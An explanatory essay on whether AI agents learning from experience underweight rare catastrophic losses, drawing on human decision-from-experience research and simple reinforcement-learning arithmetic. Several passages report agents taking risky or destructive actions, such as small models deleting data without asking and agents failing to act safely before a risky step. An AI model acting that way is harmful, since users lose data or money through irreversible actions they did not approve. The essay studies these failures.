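# Do AI agents that learn from experience underweight rare catastrophes?

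## Rare losses, small samples and what counts as underweighting

In a decision from experience, the chooser knows the options only from trying them or watching their results. In a decision from description, the chooser first reads the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Psychologists have found that people who read the odds tend to choose as if unlikely outcomes were more probable than they are, while people who learn from experience tend to choose as if those outcomes were less probable than they are. This difference is called the description-experience gap.

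As AI systems learn more from the results of their own actions, it matters more whether they also discount unlikely dangers. According to Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), Turing Award winner Richard Sutton and David Silver, known for the Go program AlphaGo, argue that AI is moving from learning only from human data to learning from its own interactions.

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues give an everyday example in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*. A parent who looks up the side effects of a childhood vaccine reads that about 1 child in 14,000 has seizures. The family doctor knows the same figure and also remembers many vaccinated patients, hardly any of whom had trouble. The two may disagree about the vaccine even though both have their facts right.

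### Expected value and "as if" weights

Calling a weight too small requires a standard for the right one. The usual standard is expected value, the sum of each outcome's value times its probability:

EV = Σ pᵢxᵢ

Suppose an agent can finish a task by a safe route, which gives a reward of 0, or by a shortcut. The shortcut nearly always gives a reward of 1, but with probability 1 in 10,000 it gives −20,000. The expected value of the shortcut is 0.9999 × 1 − 0.0001 × 20,000, or about −1, so an agent that maximises expected value never takes it.

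Now suppose the agent does take the shortcut. An observer can't see the weight it gave the loss, but can infer a limit on that weight from the choice. If a weight w replaces the true probability, the shortcut beats the safe route when (1 − w) − 20,000w is above zero, which means when w is below 1 in 20,001. So the agent chose as if the loss happened at less than half its true rate. An agent underweights an outcome when it chooses as if the outcome were less likely than it is. Hertwig and colleagues use the term in the same sense as prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of risky choice, in which weights are inferred from people's choices rather than their stated beliefs. An agent can therefore underweight an outcome while holding an accurate belief about it, or no belief at all.

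They defined a rare event as one with a probability of 20% or less, "somewhat arbitrarily" by their own account. The loss in the shortcut is 2,000 times rarer than that limit, and this changes which explanations are likely.

### How often a learner misses a rare loss

If an event has probability p on each independent try, the chance that it never occurs in n tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. For the shortcut, that chance is 90% after 1,000 tries and 37% after 10,000. It takes about 30,000 tries for 95% of learners to experience the loss at least once.

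The records of different learners then look very different:

| Losses met | Share of learners after 1,000 tries | Average payoff they have seen | Share of learners after 10,000 tries | Average payoff they have seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | +1 | 37% | +1 |
| One | 9% | −19 | 37% | −1 |
| Two or more | 0.5% | −39 or worse | 26% | −3 or worse |

Averaged over all learners, the payoff is the correct −1 in both cases, so the sampling is unbiased. After 1,000 tries, though, the shortcut looks like pure gain in nine learners' records out of ten, and in the tenth it looks about nineteen times worse than it is.

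A small sample is generally more likely to under-represent a rare event than to over-represent it. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% event. The expected count is two per person, and 285 people see the event exactly twice, 323 see it more often, and 392 see it once or never. This imbalance is mild, but it grows as the event gets rarer relative to the sample size. If an event has probability p and each learner has fewer than about 0.7/p tries, more than half of learners never see it. For a loss with a probability of 1 in 10,000, that threshold is about 6,900 tries.

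An observer who knows the true odds can easily mistake the effect of a small sample for a bias in the chooser. *Decisions from experience = sampling error + prospect theory* (Fox and Hadar, 2006) considers a choice between a 2.5% chance of 32 points and a 25% chance of 3 points. If 100 people try each option eight times, about 82 of them see only zeros from the 32-point option. Of those 82, about 73 see at least one 3 from the other option. They choose the 3-point option, and the experimenter, who knows that the 32-point option has the higher expected value, records underweighting.

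Experiments also differ in the feedback they give the learner. *The description–experience gap in risky choice*, a 2009 review by Hertwig and Erev, distinguishes three set-ups. In the sampling set-up, people draw from the options for free and then make one choice that counts. In the other two, every draw counts. Partial feedback shows only what the chosen option paid, while full feedback also shows what the other option would have paid.

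Partial feedback adds another distortion, the hot-stove effect, named after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and never sat on any stove again. A learner that suffers a loss early drops the option and gathers no more evidence about it. Agents that suffer the loss stop taking the shortcut, so those still taking it have not yet had the loss.

### Two ways for an AI system to learn from outcomes

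Reinforcement learning changes the system itself. A neural network acts, receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. In the notation of Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, the algorithm looks for a policy π, the rule that picks actions, with the highest expected total reward:

J(π) = E[Σ Rₜ]

This objective is an expected value, so it weights the loss of 20,000 by its true probability, and a system that maximised J would not take the shortcut. But training has to estimate J from a finite number of attempts, so the figures in the table apply. If none of those attempts hits the loss, no adjustment discourages the shortcut.

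The other kind of learner is a language model whose weights stay fixed. Before each new attempt, its input contains its earlier attempts and the reward for each, a method called in-context reinforcement learning. Song and colleagues tried it on arithmetic puzzles, creative writing, simulated science experiments and competition mathematics. Answers improved as the model accumulated attempts and rewards, and performance fell when the rewards were left out. They conclude that the model does something like reinforcement learning as it reads.

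Kwon, Koh and colleagues dispute this in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (2026). They kept the earlier attempts in the input but reversed the rewards (so that good attempts had low scores), replaced them with random numbers, or deleted them. In each case, the model improved over successive attempts almost as much as it did with the true rewards. In a second test, they gave six models a fixed set of past attempts. This record improved performance in 147 of the 360 pairings of a model with a coding problem, but true rewards beat both random and reversed ones in only 14 of those 147.

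Their measurements of copying are more worrying for rare losses. One model reproduced its own worst past attempt 0.7% of the time when its input contained no record of past attempts, 3.1% when it contained the attempts without their rewards, and 2.5% when it also contained the true, low reward. The low reward deterred the model a little, but showing the attempt increased copying by more. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports a similar effect in small models that call software tools. In every model tested, the record of a failed call made the model more likely, on balance, to repeat that call.

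Neither result shows how a large model would respond to a record of a real disaster. Kwon and colleagues used small and mid-range models, and their coding rewards ran only from 0 to 1, where a bad attempt means a few failed tests. A recorded reward of −20,000 might stand out more. Still, it would be unsafe to assume that a loss in the context affects a language model the way a penalty affects a network during training.

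A language model also differs from the learners in the psychology experiments because it has read many accounts of disasters, such as wiped disks and lost money. A network that starts from random weights and learns a game, by contrast, has no information about a loss it has not met. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, found that models recognised a risky action from a short description more than 98% of the time. A language model therefore never learns from experience alone. It may have read that deleting files is dangerous in general, but it can't have read how often this particular shortcut fails on this particular system. Its choices mix description with experience, and the effects of such mixtures are hard to predict even in people. Hertwig and Erev report that just describing the possible outcomes to people who are sampling seems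 to make the rare ones count for more.

### Five causes of the same choice

At least five different faults could explain an agent's observed choice to take the shortcut. Fox and Hadar split the human case into three steps. Sampling error is the difference between the true probability of an outcome and the frequency a person met. Judgement error is the difference between that frequency and the person's estimate of it. Weighting proper is the remaining step, from that estimate to its influence on the choice. AI agents need a finer division because they can lose information about an outcome, or about its size, in ways that people mostly do not.

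The simplest possibility is that the agent never experienced the loss. Its choice is then reasonable given its evidence, and we can't infer from it how the agent weighs rare losses. An experimenter can check the training log or the context to see whether the loss appeared. They can also add the loss to the record at its true rate and see whether the choice changes. Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2020), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, use this second method with people and decks of cards. Participants turn over every card in the deck once, so they see the true frequencies.

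An agent may instead have met the loss and forgotten it. Cubitt and colleagues test for this in people by giving one group, but not another, a table of everything drawn so far. A language model can forget a loss because it is left out of the prompt. Kwon and colleagues give the model at most ten past attempts, picked at random when there are more, so one disaster among 1,000 attempts would be missing from 99% of prompts. A trained network has no such list to consult, and later updates can overwrite the effect of an old penalty. The sign of forgetting is that the log contains the loss but the agent behaves as if it never happened, until someone replays the loss in training or restores it to the prompt.

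An agent underweights a rare loss in the strict sense when the loss is in its record at the true rate, it can report that rate, and it takes the shortcut anyway. To detect this, an experimenter asks for the probability as well as the choice. In people, the two can disagree. Barron and Yechiam (2009), in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, found individuals who overestimated the chance of a loss and still chose as if it were rarer than it was. Szollosi, Liang and Konstantinidis (2019), in *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events*, reply that such people are acting consistently with a mistaken belief that the sequence of outcomes has a pattern they can exploit. Someone who thinks he can tell when the loss is due may give it a high probability overall and still gamble on the tries he considers safe. In language models, a stated probability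 may come from general training text and have little to do with what drives the choice.

One cause of underweighting is recency, the tendency to weight recent outcomes more heavily than earlier ones. An agent with strong recency overreacts to a rare loss on the next try and neglects it on nearly all the others, so it briefly switches to the safer option after each loss. In *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, Horowitz and Plonsky (2025) observed this pattern in two language models.

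Another fault is to record the loss but not its true size. If a training program caps every penalty at −1, the shortcut is worth 0.9999 − 0.0001, or almost +1, and even a learner with unlimited data and perfect memory would keep taking it. A log that lists an event as "failed" without the size of the loss creates a similar problem. *CASEL* (2026), a proposal for checking an agent's actions before they run, gives the example of two actions that each have a 20% chance of error. One is a search that the agent can repeat, and the other is a money transfer that nobody can reverse. A safety check based only on the chance of error would treat them the same.

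An experimenter can test whether an agent registers the size of a loss by making the loss larger while holding its probability fixed. An agent that gives the loss too little weight will eventually switch to the safe route, but one that doesn't register its size will not. An agent that ignores the loss altogether won't switch either, so the experimenter should also raise the probability. With the penalty capped at −1, a learner that tracks frequencies correctly gives up the shortcut once more than half of its tries fail, while one that ignores the loss never does.

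The remaining cause is that the agent doesn't realize it is taking a risk. It may know accurately how much harm losing a live database would do and delete one anyway, because it mistakes the folder for a temporary copy. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) describes a household robot that opens a window to let out smoke and fails to foresee that the wind will blow loose papers into a spill. In such cases the harm may be close to certain once the agent acts, and it looks rare only because the circumstances that produce it are rare.

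The natural test is to tell the agent what the action will do and see whether it stops. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) built a simulated office in which each tool is labelled according to whether it computes something, reads data, changes data in a way that someone can correct later, or does something irreversible, such as sending an email. By default, the models did not see these labels. Small language models deleted without asking, which the researchers attribute to a failure to reason about what a call does. Adding the labels to the tool descriptions made trained models only slightly more likely to ask for confirmation with unfamiliar tools, so missing information cannot fully explain their behaviour with those tools.

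Tang and colleagues ran a more detailed version of the test, presenting models with 328 episodes in which an agent had done something risky, each in three forms. Models almost always called the action risky when they read an abstract description of it, and did so 78% of the time on average when they read the full log of the episode. When they were placed just before the risky step and left to act, they behaved safely in 5% to 26% of cases, depending on the model.

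The drop from description to log fits an agent that knows about a danger in general but does not recognise it in a particular case. The further drop from log to task is harder to interpret, because asking whether a log is risky directs attention to risk in a way that an ordinary task does not. A model that answers correctly afterwards may not have considered the danger beforehand. Consistent with this, telling one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to be careful raised its safe share from 18% to 55%. The low figures don't measure how often agents misbehave in general, because the researchers selected episodes that had already gone wrong and counted only the top safety score as a pass. The models date from 2023 to early 2025.

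### Telling all of these from a taste for risk

An agent could also judge the probability, size and consequences of a loss correctly and still gamble because it likes risk. Economists model this taste by replacing each amount x with a utility u(x). The agent then maximises Σ pᵢu(xᵢ) and may prefer a risky option to a sure one with a higher expected value. A single risky choice can't distinguish a taste for risk from underweighting, but a mirrored pair of choices can.

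Suppose a detour loses 1 on nearly every use and gains 20,000 once in 10,000 uses. Its expected value is about +1, and its outcomes are as widely spread as the shortcut's. A risk-seeking agent takes both the shortcut and the detour. An agent that chooses as if rare outcomes were rarer than they are takes the shortcut and refuses the detour, and loses expected value both times. Horowitz and Plonsky used a similar pair of gambles, with rare outcomes that occur 10% of the time. One gamble usually gains 1 and sometimes loses 10, the other usually loses 1 and sometimes gains 10, and the alternative to each is a certain zero.

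In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) fit a model of choice to the decisions of language models, with one parameter for the taste for risk and another for the weight given to small probabilities. Both equal 1 in an agent that maximises expected value, and the second rises above 1 when the agent underweights rare outcomes. The method can separate the two parameters only to the extent that the gambles differ, and the study uses three basic pairs of gambles.

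Mirrored gambles and fitted weights rule out a taste for risk, but they don't separate the other causes. An agent that has never encountered the rare outcome of either gamble will take the shortcut and refuse the detour, just as an agent that underweights those outcomes would. A cruder check is to tell the agent the odds and the amounts. If it still takes the shortcut, it either likes the risk or handles stated odds badly. If it switches to the safe route, the fault lies somewhere in how it learned. For a language model, a switch doesn't show which part of the learning was at fault, because one sentence of warning supplies the missing loss, restores its size and points out the consequence all at once.

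## How people treat rare losses they learn about by experience

Psychologists have given the same gambles to people who read the odds and to people who have to discover them. Hertwig and colleagues ran the best-known of these experiments in 2004, with 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Half of the students read each gamble's outcomes and probabilities on a screen. The other half saw two unmarked buttons, pressed them as often as they liked to draw outcomes for free, and then picked one button for a single draw that counted. Each student faced three of six problems, so each group's results on a given problem come from 25 people.

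One problem resembles the choice between a safe route and a dangerous shortcut. Students chose between a sure loss of 3 points and a gamble with a 10% chance of losing 32 points and otherwise nothing. On average, the gamble loses slightly more, 3.2 points. Of the students who read the odds, 36% gambled, compared with 72% of those who learned by drawing sample outcomes.

| Option with the higher expected value | Alternative | Rare outcome | Share choosing the better option, odds stated | Share choosing the better option, odds learned by drawing |
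|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4 | 3 for sure | 0 (20%) | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of 4 | 25% chance of 3 | 4 (20%) | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for sure | 10% chance of losing 32 | −32 (10%) | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for sure | 80% chance of losing 4 | 0 (20%) | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of 32 | 3 for sure | 32 (10%) | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of 32 | 25% chance of 3 | 32 (2.5%) | 64% | 12% |

All six differences are in the direction expected if people give rare outcomes less weight after drawing, and five are statistically significant. In the first and fourth problems, neglecting the rare outcome happened to favour the better option, so drawing didn't always lead to worse choices.

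The students who drew stopped early, after a median of 15 draws, or about seven per button. Averaged over the problems, 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In the problem with the loss of 32, 12 students saw the loss less often than expected, which with about seven draws means they never saw it. All 12 gambled, compared with six of the other 13.

Those 13 are the ones to check for underweighting. Someone who draws the loss once in seven tries sees an average of about −4.6, clearly worse than a sure −3, and 46% of this group gambled anyway. But 36% of the students who read the odds gambled too, and 13 people are too few to distinguish the two rates. So for the problem closest to a catastrophe, the 2004 data show that people ignore a loss they haven't seen, but they don't show whether people who have seen it give it too little weight.

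The stakes were also tiny, so the students had little reason to keep drawing. At 2 cents a point, the worst outcome cost 64 cents, and choosing the gamble over the sure loss cost less than half a cent on average.

### When every choice counts

In the 2004 sampling design, people could explore the options without risking losses. An AI agent in training usually can't, because each try also counts toward its reward. The partial-feedback design is closer to the agent's situation, because people can learn more about a doubtful option only by risking its losses.

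*Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) reanalyses a 2003 experiment in which Greg Barron and Ido Erev used partial feedback and 400 choices per problem. Offered the same choice between a sure loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32, the 24 participants gambled 60% of the time. At that rate, an average participant would gamble about 240 times and lose about 24 times, so most of them must have known about the loss. The hot-stove effect can't explain their gambling either, since it makes people avoid an option after a bad outcome.

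Some participants could still have been lucky, so Barron and Ursino kept only those whose observed rate of the rare outcome was within one standard deviation of the expected rate. In the problem with the loss of 32, the 11 remaining people gambled on 67% of their choices. In two of the six problems, though, the better option became significantly more popular once the unusual samples were removed. People chose the 10% chance of winning 32 over a sure 3 on 43% of choices, up from 27%. Uneven samples therefore explain some of the apparent underweighting of rare gains in this experiment, but nothing suggests that they explain the gambling on a rare loss.

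Barron and Ursino then ran a full-feedback experiment in which 24 students chose, for 100 rounds, between a sure loss of 3 and a 15% chance of losing 20. To rule out the effect of luck, everyone saw the same sequence of outcomes for both buttons, with exactly 15 large losses. The students gambled on 74% of rounds overall and on 80% of the last 50. During those last 50 rounds, they also estimated the chance that the large loss would come next, and their average estimate was 27%. If that estimate were correct, gambling would bring an average loss of 5.4 points a round, compared with 3 for the safe button.

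Since the two buttons had the same expected value, a preference for risk when facing losses could explain some of this. Szollosi and colleagues' explanation, that people think they can tell when a loss is due, could account for the high estimates. The order of the outcomes also matters, because 10 of the 15 losses came in the first 50 rounds. Over the last 50, a student who weighted all past outcomes equally would have put the gamble's average loss at about 3.3 points and mostly played safe, while one who looked only at recent rounds would have put it at about 2 points and gambled. The students' choices fit a reliance on recent rounds better, so recency could produce this result without a separate tendency to discount rare events.

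### How large the gap is

In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig pooled the raw data from experiments with the sampling design, covering more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. They measured the gap between description and experience in two ways. The share of choices people made as if rare outcomes mattered differed by 9.7 percentage points, and the share that prospect theory correctly predicted differed by 13.4 points.

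The gap depended heavily on the kind of problem. It was 20.2 points when one option was safe and the other risky, but about 7.5 when both were risky. Wulff and colleagues suggest that two risky options can each contain a rare outcome, and that the effects of neglecting both may cancel out. An agent that can decline a dangerous action is choosing between a safe option and a risky one, so the larger gap is more relevant to catastrophes. In choices between a safe and a risky option, the gap also grew as the rare outcome became rarer.

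People in these experiments drew a median of 20 times, and only 14 times when one option was safe. In 36% of trials, at least one possible outcome never appeared. People drew about two more samples when losses were possible, and in one experiment by Robin Hau and colleagues, raising the stakes tenfold increased the number of draws from 11 to 33. The extra draws help a good deal when the rare outcome has a probability of 10%. But if its probability is 1 in 10,000, someone who took all 33 draws from the risky option would still miss it 99.7% of the time. The effect of small samples follows from arithmetic, so we can be confident that it extends to these rarer losses and is stronger for them.

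It is harder to say how much of the gap would remain if people had seen enough draws. Several experimenters have tried to reduce or remove sampling error, for example by making people draw 100 times or by showing one group, as stated odds, the frequencies that another group had drawn. Across these studies, Wulff and colleagues find an average gap of 14.8 points, with results ranging from 3.5 to 26.1. The 14.8 and the 9.7 come from different sets of studies and problems, so comparing them doesn't show that removing sampling error widens the gap.

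They also searched their own collection for trials in which people had happened to see roughly the right frequencies, and still found a gap in five of the six problems with enough data. The matching was loose, because the frequency of the nonzero outcome only had to be within a tenth of its true value. For an 80% chance of winning 4, the rare zero could have come up anywhere between 12% and 28% of the time.

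If a gap between choices from experience and choices from description remains after every correction, it does not necessarily mean that people underweight rare events in the sense used here. People who read the odds tend to overweight rare events, so people who learn from experience could weight those events correctly and still choose differently. Wulff and colleagues' results partly support this reading. In choices between a safe and a risky option, people who had learned by drawing samples weighted outcomes roughly in proportion to how often they had seen them, although Wulff and colleagues advise caution about this estimate. When people who drew samples had seen every outcome, 66% of their choices favoured the option with the better average in their sample. Among people who read the odds, 55% of choices favoured the option with the higher expected value.

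In 2004, Hertwig and colleagues split each student's draws into halves and found that the later half predicted 75% of final choices and the earlier half 59%. The meta-analysis by Wulff and colleagues also found this recency effect, but only when people decided for themselves when to stop drawing, not when the experimenter fixed the number of draws. They suspect that people stop when an outcome settles their choice, which would make the last draws look influential even if nobody had forgotten the earlier ones.

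### Sampling error or weighting?

Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that the gap in the original experiment was almost entirely sampling error. They applied prospect theory to the 2004 data, first using the true probabilities and then the frequencies each student had drawn. The theory predicted most choices incorrectly from the true probabilities, but it predicted most of them correctly from the drawn frequencies, about as often as it did for students who had read the odds. On this account, the students did overweight rare events, but only those they had seen.

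Fox and Hadar then repeated the experiment with 46 students at Ben Gurion University and also asked them to estimate the probabilities. The estimates closely followed the frequencies the students had drawn, with a median correlation of 0.97. Prospect theory matched 40% of choices when they used the true probabilities and 63% when they used the students' estimates.

This is good evidence that sampling error was the main cause in that experiment, but weaker evidence that it was the only one. The theory predicted 63% of two-way choices correctly, which leaves plenty of room for other influences. The students' estimates were also off by a median of 6 percentage points, which is minor for an 80% outcome but more than twice the probability of the 2.5% outcome.

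Barron and Ursino tested the claim by removing sampling error. They gave 121 students in the Boston area boxes of 100 balls. Some students read the odds, while the rest drew every ball before choosing and had paper for keeping a tally, which most did. The risky box held a 10% chance of $40 in one version and a 20% chance of $20 in the other. To cancel out personal tastes for risk, the researchers had first adjusted the alternative until each student was nearly indifferent between the two. Of the students who read the odds, 56% chose the risky box, against 38% of those who drew the balls. Something besides sampling error must have caused this difference. However, the rare outcomes were wins, so the experiment doesn't show how people treat a rare loss after seeing it at its true rate.

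Cubitt and colleagues at Nottingham separated the possible causes more finely. They assigned 198 people to five groups. One group read the odds. Three groups turned over all 40 cards in a deck, but differed in whether they had a record of the cards and whether they knew they had seen the whole deck. The last group saw only 18 cards, so their sample could not match the true odds. Everyone then chose between a gamble on the deck and various sure amounts of money.

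The overall gap was 9.35 points, close to the average in the meta-analysis. When the researchers examined each cause on its own, only seeing the rare card too seldom had a statistically significant effect on the raw choices. They also estimated how much weight people gave each probability, and found that when people had seen the true frequencies, they generally gave rare events more weight than the probabilities warranted, even though they had learned about them by experience.

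In one exception, people who had seen the whole deck but had no record of it did not overweight a 2.5% chance of the prize, and they gave it significantly less weight than people who read the odds did. Memory may therefore matter most for the rarest events, although this is one result among many comparisons.

The Nottingham results may differ from Barron and Ursino's because people at Nottingham turned over coloured cards and learned only afterwards what each colour was worth. *How to change the weight of rare events in decisions from experience* reports four experiments with 489 people, who took more risks and overweighted rare events when they learned the values after sampling. Someone who sees a colour come up once in 40 cards and later learns that it is worth £16 can think about that card again, whereas someone who sees the payoffs as they arrive may already have formed an overall impression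 of the option. AI agents in training normally receive the reward along with the outcome, so the Nottingham result may not apply to them.

Other estimates of how people weight experienced events are just as divided. Of the 32 analyses that Wulff and colleagues list, 12 found underweighting, 14 found overweighting, and the other six fell in between or were inconclusive. Some of the division may come from study design. Adrian Camilleri and Ben Newell compared designs and found clear underweighting when people made repeated choices that counted, but not when they sampled outcomes without consequences. If that holds generally, the case for real underweighting is strongest in the kind of learning most like an AI agent's.

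None of these experiments can settle how people would weight a loss with a probability of 1 in 10,000. To show people such a loss at its true rate, an experimenter would need a deck of at least 10,000 cards. Barron and Ursino introduce their work with deaths under general anaesthesia, which occur in about 5 per 100,000 patients, but the rare outcomes in their experiments have probabilities of 10% to 20%. The Nottingham team tested probabilities as low as 2.5%, or one card in 40, and its participants could do no worse than win nothing. Applying either side's conclusion to real catastrophes means assuming that the same pattern holds for events hundreds of times rarer and for losses of a different kind.

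### Whether extreme losses stand out in memory

Catastrophes are extreme as well as rare, and their extremity could lead people to overweight them. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, argue that a mind with little time should think of extreme outcomes more often than their probability warrants. Suppose an action has a one-in-a-million chance of a loss of a billion, and its other possible outcomes matter little. Someone who imagines outcomes at their true rates would have to imagine almost 700,000 to have an even chance of thinking of the disaster at least once.

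In their model, each experience leaves a memory whose strength depends on how far the outcome was from what the person is used to. If u is the value of an outcome, ū the usual value and p the outcome's probability, the outcome comes to mind with a probability proportional to

p × |u − ū|

The person recalls a few outcomes in this way and averages them, giving the extreme ones less weight to partly correct for how easily they came to mind. In the one-in-a-million example, a single recollection brings up the disaster more than 99% of the time.

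Under the shortcut from the previous section, and taking the usual value as zero, a learner who has met one loss in 10,000 tries has 9,999 memories of strength 1 and one of strength 20,000. The loss comes to mind two times out of three, compared with once in 10,000 times if the learner recalled outcomes only by their frequency. This mechanism can protect people from forgetting a catastrophe they have lived through, but it does not correct undersampling. After 10,000 tries, 37% of learners have not met the loss, so they have no memory of it to strengthen.

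Lieder and colleagues tested the model by asking 100 people online how many American adults had experienced various events in 2015. They analysed the answers of the 78 who passed attention checks. The more extreme an event seemed, the more people overestimated its frequency, with a rank correlation of 0.46 across 37 events. They overestimated murders by a factor of 159 and slightly underestimated headaches. But most people know about murders from the news, and earlier research had linked such overestimates to media coverage. The survey is therefore better evidence about learning from a mixture of description and experience than about learning from experience alone.

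Laboratory experiments with gambles give more direct evidence. Christopher Madan, Elliot Ludvig and Marcia Spetch found that people recall extreme outcomes more often than equally frequent moderate ones, and that people with a stronger memory bias also give extreme outcomes more weight in their choices. In *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2024) wrote that earlier research had studied extreme outcomes and rare outcomes only separately. They combined the two in an experiment and found that people underweighted rare outcomes less when those outcomes were also extreme.

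How much protection this gives against a very large loss depends on what makes an outcome extreme. Holwerda and Newell report in *What is an extreme outcome in risky choice?* that researchers disagree about this. Some think the best and worst outcomes have a special influence simply because they are the best and worst. Others think an outcome's influence grows with its distance from the middle of the range. If distance matters, as Lieder and colleagues assume, a loss of 20,000 should stand out far more than a loss of 32. If only rank matters, a person whose worst outcome was a loss of 32 would give it as much extra attention as they would give a loss of 20,000.

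## Simple learning algorithms and rare losses

A simple learning algorithm is easier to examine than a person, because everything it remembers about an action can be a single number. With people, an experimenter has to infer from their choices how they remembered and weighed a rare loss after sampling it. Tracking the algorithm's number shows that the same learning rule can make a learner too willing or too reluctant to risk a rare loss, depending on what it sees after each choice.

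### One number per action

Many reinforcement learning methods keep an estimate of each action's value and adjust it after every outcome:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here Q is the current estimate, r is the latest reward, and the arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old Q. The difference r − Q is the prediction error, or how much better the outcome was than the estimate. The step size α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error the learner corrects. At α = 1 the estimate equals the latest reward, and at α = 0 it never changes.

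If α shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of outcomes so far, Q is the plain average of all of them. Designers often keep α constant instead so that the learner can adapt when the world changes. The latest reward then has a weight of α, and a reward from k updates earlier has a weight of α(1 − α)ᵏ, so recent rewards count more than older ones. At α = 0.1, the last 29 outcomes have 95% of the weight.

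Suppose an action pays 1 with probability 0.99 and loses 200 otherwise. Its expected value is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 200 = −1.01, so a learner should prefer a safe alternative that always pays 0. Let α be 0.1, and suppose that a long run without losses has brought Q close to 1. When a loss comes, the new estimate is 1 + 0.1 × (−200 − 1), or −19.1. Each later reward of 1 closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so after n such rewards

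Q = 1 − 20.1 × 0.9ⁿ

The learner's estimate of the bad action's value is just below zero after 28 rewards and just above zero after 29. With full feedback, the learner sees those rewards even while choosing the safe option, so it returns to the bad action 29 updates after the loss. Losses are 100 rounds apart on average, and the learner favours the bad action in about 74% of rounds, however long it trains.

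The estimate's long-run average is correct, at exactly −1.01, because the estimate is slightly too high most of the time and far too low for a short while after each loss. But the learner's choice depends only on whether the estimate is above zero at that moment, so how far it falls after a loss hardly matters.

The problem gets worse as losses become rarer. The shortcut from the first section pays 1 and loses 20,000 once in 10,000 tries. Its expected value is again about −1, but the estimate recovers 73 updates after a loss, so the learner favours the shortcut more than 99% of the time. If the loss were 2 million, recovery would take 116 updates. Recovery time grows only with the logarithm of the loss, while the wait between losses grows in proportion to their rarity.

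A smaller step size makes a learner with full feedback less likely to favour the action that can lose 200, though with α = 0.01 it still does so a little over a quarter of the time. Among learners that keep a plain average, only about 3% favour that action after 1,000 outcomes. But they adapt slowly, since a plain average of 1,000 old outcomes barely moves when the odds change.

*On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability* (Ameloot, 2016) gives an extreme example of recency. One action always gives a reward of 1. The other gives 5 for 800 tries, then −10 for the next 800, and keeps alternating. A learner with a constant step size of 0.25 keeps changing its estimate of the second action and never settles. Ameloot proposes a rule that permanently rules out an action the first time it leads to a signal of harm. A learner using this rule never rules out a way of behaving that avoids all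 such signals.

That fixes the recency problem, but it also discards information about how often the harm occurs. An action that loses 50 once in 100 tries and gains 1 otherwise is worth 0.49 on average, but the learner would reject it after one loss as firmly as it rejects the action that loses 200. The learner also has to encounter each kind of harm once before it can avoid it.

### What the learner sees after each choice

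With partial feedback, a learner updates its estimate of an action only when it takes that action. A learner that always picks the action with the higher estimate will try the risky action until the first loss, then switch to the safe option and never update the risky estimate again. Switching is correct for the action that loses 200 but a mistake for the one that loses 50, and the learner will never discover that mistake.

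Designers therefore usually add some exploration. The simplest method, ε-greedy, picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest estimate. When there are two actions, a learner with ε = 0.1 tries the less favoured one in 5% of rounds. Recovering from a loss of 200 takes 29 such tries, or about 580 rounds, and there is a 25% chance of another loss during those tries.

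The table shows the percentage of rounds in which the learner's estimate favours the risky action, over a long run with α = 0.1. An ideal learner would score 0% in the middle column and 100% in the last.

| What the learner sees | Action that loses 200 (worth −1.01) | Action that loses 50 (worth +0.49) |
|---|---|---|
| Own outcomes, no exploration | 0% after the first loss | 0% after the first loss |
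| Own outcomes, ε = 0.1 | 13% | 22% |
| Own outcomes, ε = 0.5 | 49% | 65% |
| Outcomes of both options | 74% | 85% |

The kind of feedback has a larger effect than the quality of the action. Yet every row has the same update rule, the same odds and the same typical sequence of estimates from one update to the next. The rows differ only in how long each estimate lasts. With ε = 0.1, a learner updates a positive estimate in 95% of rounds and a negative one in 5%, so negative estimates last 19 times as long.

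Exploration therefore makes the learner more willing to take the bad action as well as the good one, because it speeds up recovery from any loss. An observer who saw only the last row might conclude that the algorithm underweights rare losses, while the second row alone might suggest that it overweights them.

### The hot stove effect

Organisation theorists described the timid side of this behaviour long before it became a concern in AI. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) attributed people's and firms' seeming aversion to risk and change to the hot stove effect, which can occur without any actual aversion. Learners drop options that start badly but keep trying options that start well, so they correct excess optimism but not excess pessimism. This biases them against risky or new options.

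Denrell and March found that the bias shrinks when learning is slower, less precise or less reliable in what it recalls. In the worked example, a loss of 50 takes an estimate of 1 down to −4.1 at α = 0.1 but only to 0.49 at α = 0.01, so the slower learner keeps choosing what is in fact a good action. They also point out that such a learner persists for longer with options that really are bad. At α = 0.004, an estimate of 1 stays above zero even after a loss of 200.

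The bias can appear even if a learner never completely abandons an option. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) considers someone who draws twice from payoffs with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, then takes ten more draws if the first two average above zero and only one more otherwise. Across many such people, the final averages have a mean of −0.14, and 59% of them are negative. This happens because ten more draws shrink a first average of +1 to about 0.17 on average, while one more draw shrinks a first average of −1 only to about −0.67.

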